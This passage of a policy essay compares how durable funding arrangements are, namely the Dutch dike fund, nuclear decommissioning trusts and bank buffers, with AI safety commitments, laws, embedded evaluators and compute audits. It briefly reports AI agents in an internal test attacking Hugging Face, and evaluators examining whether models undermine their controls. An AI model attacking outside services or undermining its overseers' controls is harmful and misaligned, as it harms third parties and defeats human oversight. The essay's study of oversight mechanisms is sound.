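Parliament votes on the fund every year and could cut it. In 2008 an advisory committee proposed a more independent fund, fed by loans and natural gas revenue, but the government kept it inside the national budget. Its protection is therefore mostly indirect. Unspent money stays in the fund at the end of the year, so delaying a project does not return anything to the Treasury. The law also sets a safety standard for each stretch of main dike, and the water boards have to inspect their dikes against it. If the government cut the money,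 it would still be responsible for meeting the standard.

These rules have not kept every dike in good condition. Inspections published in 2011 found that about a third of the main defences did not meet the legal standards of the time. The current programme, which is supposed to strengthen about 1,500 km of dikes by 2050, is behind schedule and costs more than planners expected. But the Dutch know how far behind they are, because the inspections continue whether or not there has been a flood.

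### Nuclear decommissioning trusts

Since 1988, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required owners of American nuclear power stations to show that money will be available to dismantle them, because a station earns nothing after it closes and its owner may by then be bankrupt. Most owners do this by paying into a trust they do not control, often with money collected through customers' electricity bills.

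The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a minimum for each reactor's decommissioning trust. For a large reactor of the most common type, it is $105 million in 1986 prices, which the owner must adjust for the rising cost of labour, energy and waste disposal. While the reactor is running, the owner may withdraw only 3% of the minimum, for planning. Another 20% becomes available after the reactor closes permanently, and the rest once the owner has submitted a detailed cost estimate. Owners report their balances every two years. Together the trusts hold tens of billions of dollars.

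A trust can still hold too little money. After share prices fell in 2008, the NRC asked the owners of 18 power stations to explain how they would make up shortfalls. GAO found in 2012 that the NRC's formula gave much lower figures than the detailed estimates for several of the dozen reactors GAO checked. The NRC has also loosened the rules case by case, letting some owners use trust money to store spent fuel, which the original rule did not count as decommissioning.

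Every reactor closes eventually, so an owner can estimate the bill and save towards it. Most AI precautions are less predictable, but a trust could pay for some of them. The small core team in the earlier example costs $5 million a year. A trust of $125 million earning 4% a year above inflation could pay for the team indefinitely, and a new chief executive could not spend the money on chips.

### The bank buffer

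After the 2008 financial crisis, banking regulators from the main economies agreed on a reserve that grows in good times, called the countercyclical capital buffer. Banks already had to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The buffer lets a national regulator require more of this funding during a lending boom, normally up to 2.5% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. When a crisis comes, the regulator lowers the requirement so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

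Regulators start from a common guide that compares credit, measured as a share of GDP, with its long-term trend. The suggested buffer begins when credit is 2 percentage points above trend, rises to 1.25% at 6 points, and reaches its maximum at 10 points. Regulators may depart from the guide. They normally give banks a year's notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect at once.

Shareholders bear the cost of a bank's capital buffer, because the bank has to fund itself with more of their money and less borrowing. A bank with £400 billion of risk-weighted assets needs £8 billion of capital to meet a 2% buffer. The bank holds this capital itself, but if its capital falls into the buffer, it faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses.

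Britain's countercyclical capital buffer was 1% when Covid arrived, and the Bank of England cut it to zero in March 2020. The US Federal Reserve had kept its buffer at zero throughout the long expansion before the pandemic, so it had nothing to release. One would expect this weakness from disaster myopia, because officials have to judge a boom dangerous while it still looks harmless. Several countries, including Britain, now keep the buffer above zero in ordinary times.

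A laboratory could manage the compute it reserves for safety in the same way. The reserve would start at, say, 2%, rise with each step in measured capability, and become available for emergency work after an incident. The American experience is a reason not to start at zero.

### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

The main AI laws on catastrophic risk let each company write its own safety framework and then penalise the company for not following it.

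| Law | In force | Largest penalty | If the company rewrites its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Much the same as in California |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | It must send the new version to the EU's AI Office, which can object if the safeguards are inadequate |

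California's full requirements apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must review their frameworks yearly, report serious incidents, and not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The European Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's commitments go beyond California's requirements and include outside evaluation in many cases.

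The American penalties are small compared with the cost of a pause. In the earlier example, a laboratory saved $600 million by breaking its promise to stop. Even 100 violations in California would cost it at most $100 million. A European fine could reach $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. Breaking the promise would then cost more than it saved, on average, if the chance of the full fine were above 40%.

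A company in California can also avoid the penalty by changing its framework before it acts. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. It published the new policy and gave its reasons, as the law requires. SB 53 therefore gives people hardly any protection against a company that openly weakens its framework, although it does protect them against one that quietly ignores it.

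There has been little enforcement so far. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. It is too early to know how the case will affect safety frameworks. In Europe, even the duty to report serious incidents is uncertain, because its scope depends on one definition. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and suggests that this uncertainty may be part of the reason.

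### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside testers used to see a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this was too late to catch the Hugging Face attack, because the danger arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators are supposed to see training and internal use as well.

Anthropic has given six METR employees equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in certain sensitive categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

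METR has already used this access to question Anthropic's judgement about a trigger. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists which important evidence the evaluators could discuss and which they could not because of Anthropic's redactions, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

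OpenAI's evaluators have narrower assignments. METR will look for bad behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside OpenAI's models. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review the company's own tests.

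Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the most capable ones. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

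In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its access does not compare to this. A researcher told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme as credible and voluntary but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

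Anthropic compares its arrangement with resident bank examiners. The comparison is generous, because examiners have a legal right to enter a bank and the bank cannot remove them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Neither METR nor Transluce accepts payment for these assessments, which removes one conflict of interest but means they must find funding elsewhere. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support the work, including its funding and independence.

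### Could an evaluator verify a pause or a compute share?

None of these evaluators has publicly taken responsibility for checking how much compute goes to safety or whether a company has paused.

Someone who could see a log of every job on the company's chips could verify a pause fairly easily. METR's first assignment at OpenAI covers a single training run, so METR might be able to tell that this run had stopped, but not whether the company had moved the chips to another one. The evaluator would also need to know about chips the company rents elsewhere, and to stay for as long as the pause lasted.

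A compute share takes slightly more work to check. Suppose a laboratory says that 5% of its compute goes to safety research. An auditor could pick 1,000 hours of chip time at random from the full log and check what each was used for. About 50 should be for safety. If the true share were 2%, the auditor would expect only about 20 and would almost never find 50 by chance. It would be harder to make sure that the log is complete and that the laboratory has not relabelled ordinary product work as safety research.

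Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute as too commercially sensitive to share publicly, so under the current terms the company might be able to remove compute figures from an evaluator's report, even those given only as percentages.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone can cleanly prove or disprove. This is a strong objection to auditing a statement such as "this model is safe", but a much weaker one to auditing a promise to spend 5% or to stop for six weeks. Companies therefore have a good reason to make more promises of that kind.

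### Limits for the whole industry

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and non-binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

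Laboratories cannot simply agree among themselves to slow down, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and wants government support for them. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, because a company may install safeguards or delay its own model on its own, but an agreement on how fast everybody may go is much riskier legally.

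Congress could pass an exemption, or a regulator could set the limit itself, so that the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal. Another possibility is an industry body under government supervision. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed one in July, modelled on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

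The companies also need a shared trigger, which OpenAI's November proposal does not yet define. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be good to start with domestic regulation rather than wait for an international agreement.

Several federal laws have been proposed. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI supports, would require leading laboratories to embed outside evaluators. Amodei's November outline would add limits on how quickly AI may improve itself. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator, and would override state laws only on the safety matters that the federal law covers. Congress had passed no such law when Amodei published his outline.

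Whether such a law could stop a release will depend on its details. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework that would require the government's AI testing centre to evaluate each leading model before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, which might happen often on a budget of $10 million a year.

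Federal officials may already be blocking model releases without a law. ARI, an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, companies face an outside check, but they cannot prepare for it, and the public cannot tell whether officials are responding to danger or to something else.

### Five tests

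A precaution is more likely to last if it has a defined amount of funding, an independent holder of the money, an outside check, a penalty for withdrawal, and a scheduled review that can end the precaution. The table compares the main arrangements on these five features.

| Arrangement | Defined amount | Independent holder | Outside check | Cost of withdrawal | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
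| Dutch Delta Fund | Planned years ahead, voted yearly | No | Commissioner and dike inspections | Political, and the safety standards remain | Main strategies every six years |
| Nuclear trusts | Legal minimum | Yes | Regulator, every two years | Regulatory penalties | Ends when the site is clean |
| Bank buffer | Usually 0 to 2.5% | No | Regulator | Limits on dividends and bonuses | Regular, and can cut it to zero |
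| SB 53 | None | No | State attorney general | Small fines, none for an open rewrite | Yearly, by the company |
| EU Code | None | No | AI Office, often outside evaluators | Fines of up to 3% of turnover | At least yearly, by the company |
| METR at Anthropic | None | No | METR | Reputation | No public schedule |
| White House Accord | None | No | Outside auditors | Reputation | No binding schedule |

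The four AI arrangements are strongest on outside checks. None of them fixes an amount of money or compute, or gives anyone outside the company control over those resources. A company could halve its safety budget and still satisfy all four, as long as it did what its framework said.

Funding for evaluators and regulators may be the easiest gap to close. The American nuclear regulator recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it oversees. A 0.1% fee on the hypothetical laboratory's $10 billion compute budget would raise $10 million a year, as much as the government's AI testing centre now receives. Because the law would set the fee, no laboratory could stop paying after an unwelcome report.

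A scheduled review needs a default that determines whether a measure continues or ends when people cannot agree. The side that the default favors can win by doing nothing. Continuing is the safer default for a cheap precaution against irreversible harm. A long pause costs far more, so requiring a fresh decision every few months to extend it is more reasonable.

### What can go wrong with firm rules

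A rule that fixes the resources for a safeguard can become wasteful when the safeguard improves. In early 2025, good misuse filters used 23.7% of a laboratory's compute. A law requiring laboratories to devote that share to filters would have wasted most of it a year later, when better filters needed only about 0.9%. A rule about results, such as the share of attacks that filters must stop, would have let laboratories use the saved compute elsewhere. The Dutch standards for dikes also specify results. But the results of research are hard to measure, so a minimum budget may be the only practical rule there.

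Firm rules can also favour large companies. A $5 million audit costs 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. Lawmakers have tried to spare smaller laboratories with thresholds such as California's, but according to Lawfare, startups dispute that these free them from the burden. A revenue threshold may also let a small company with a dangerous model escape the strictest duties. Compute or measured capability is a better guide to danger than revenue.

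The hardest objection is that rules bind only the places that adopt them. The Dutch pay for dikes that protect them whatever their neighbours do. But a country that slows its AI laboratories is still exposed to AI built elsewhere, and may lose influence over how others build it. Amodei thinks the most feasible international agreement is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expects shared testing to be harder to negotiate, and limits on self-improving AI harder still.

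When a country raises the capital buffer it requires of banks, foreign banks that lend there generally have to hold the extra capital too, so they cannot undercut local banks by holding less. The EU's AI Act similarly applies to any company that offers its models in Europe, wherever it trains them. But a laboratory that keeps its most capable model for internal use may never offer it in Europe, and a model used only internally can still be dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.
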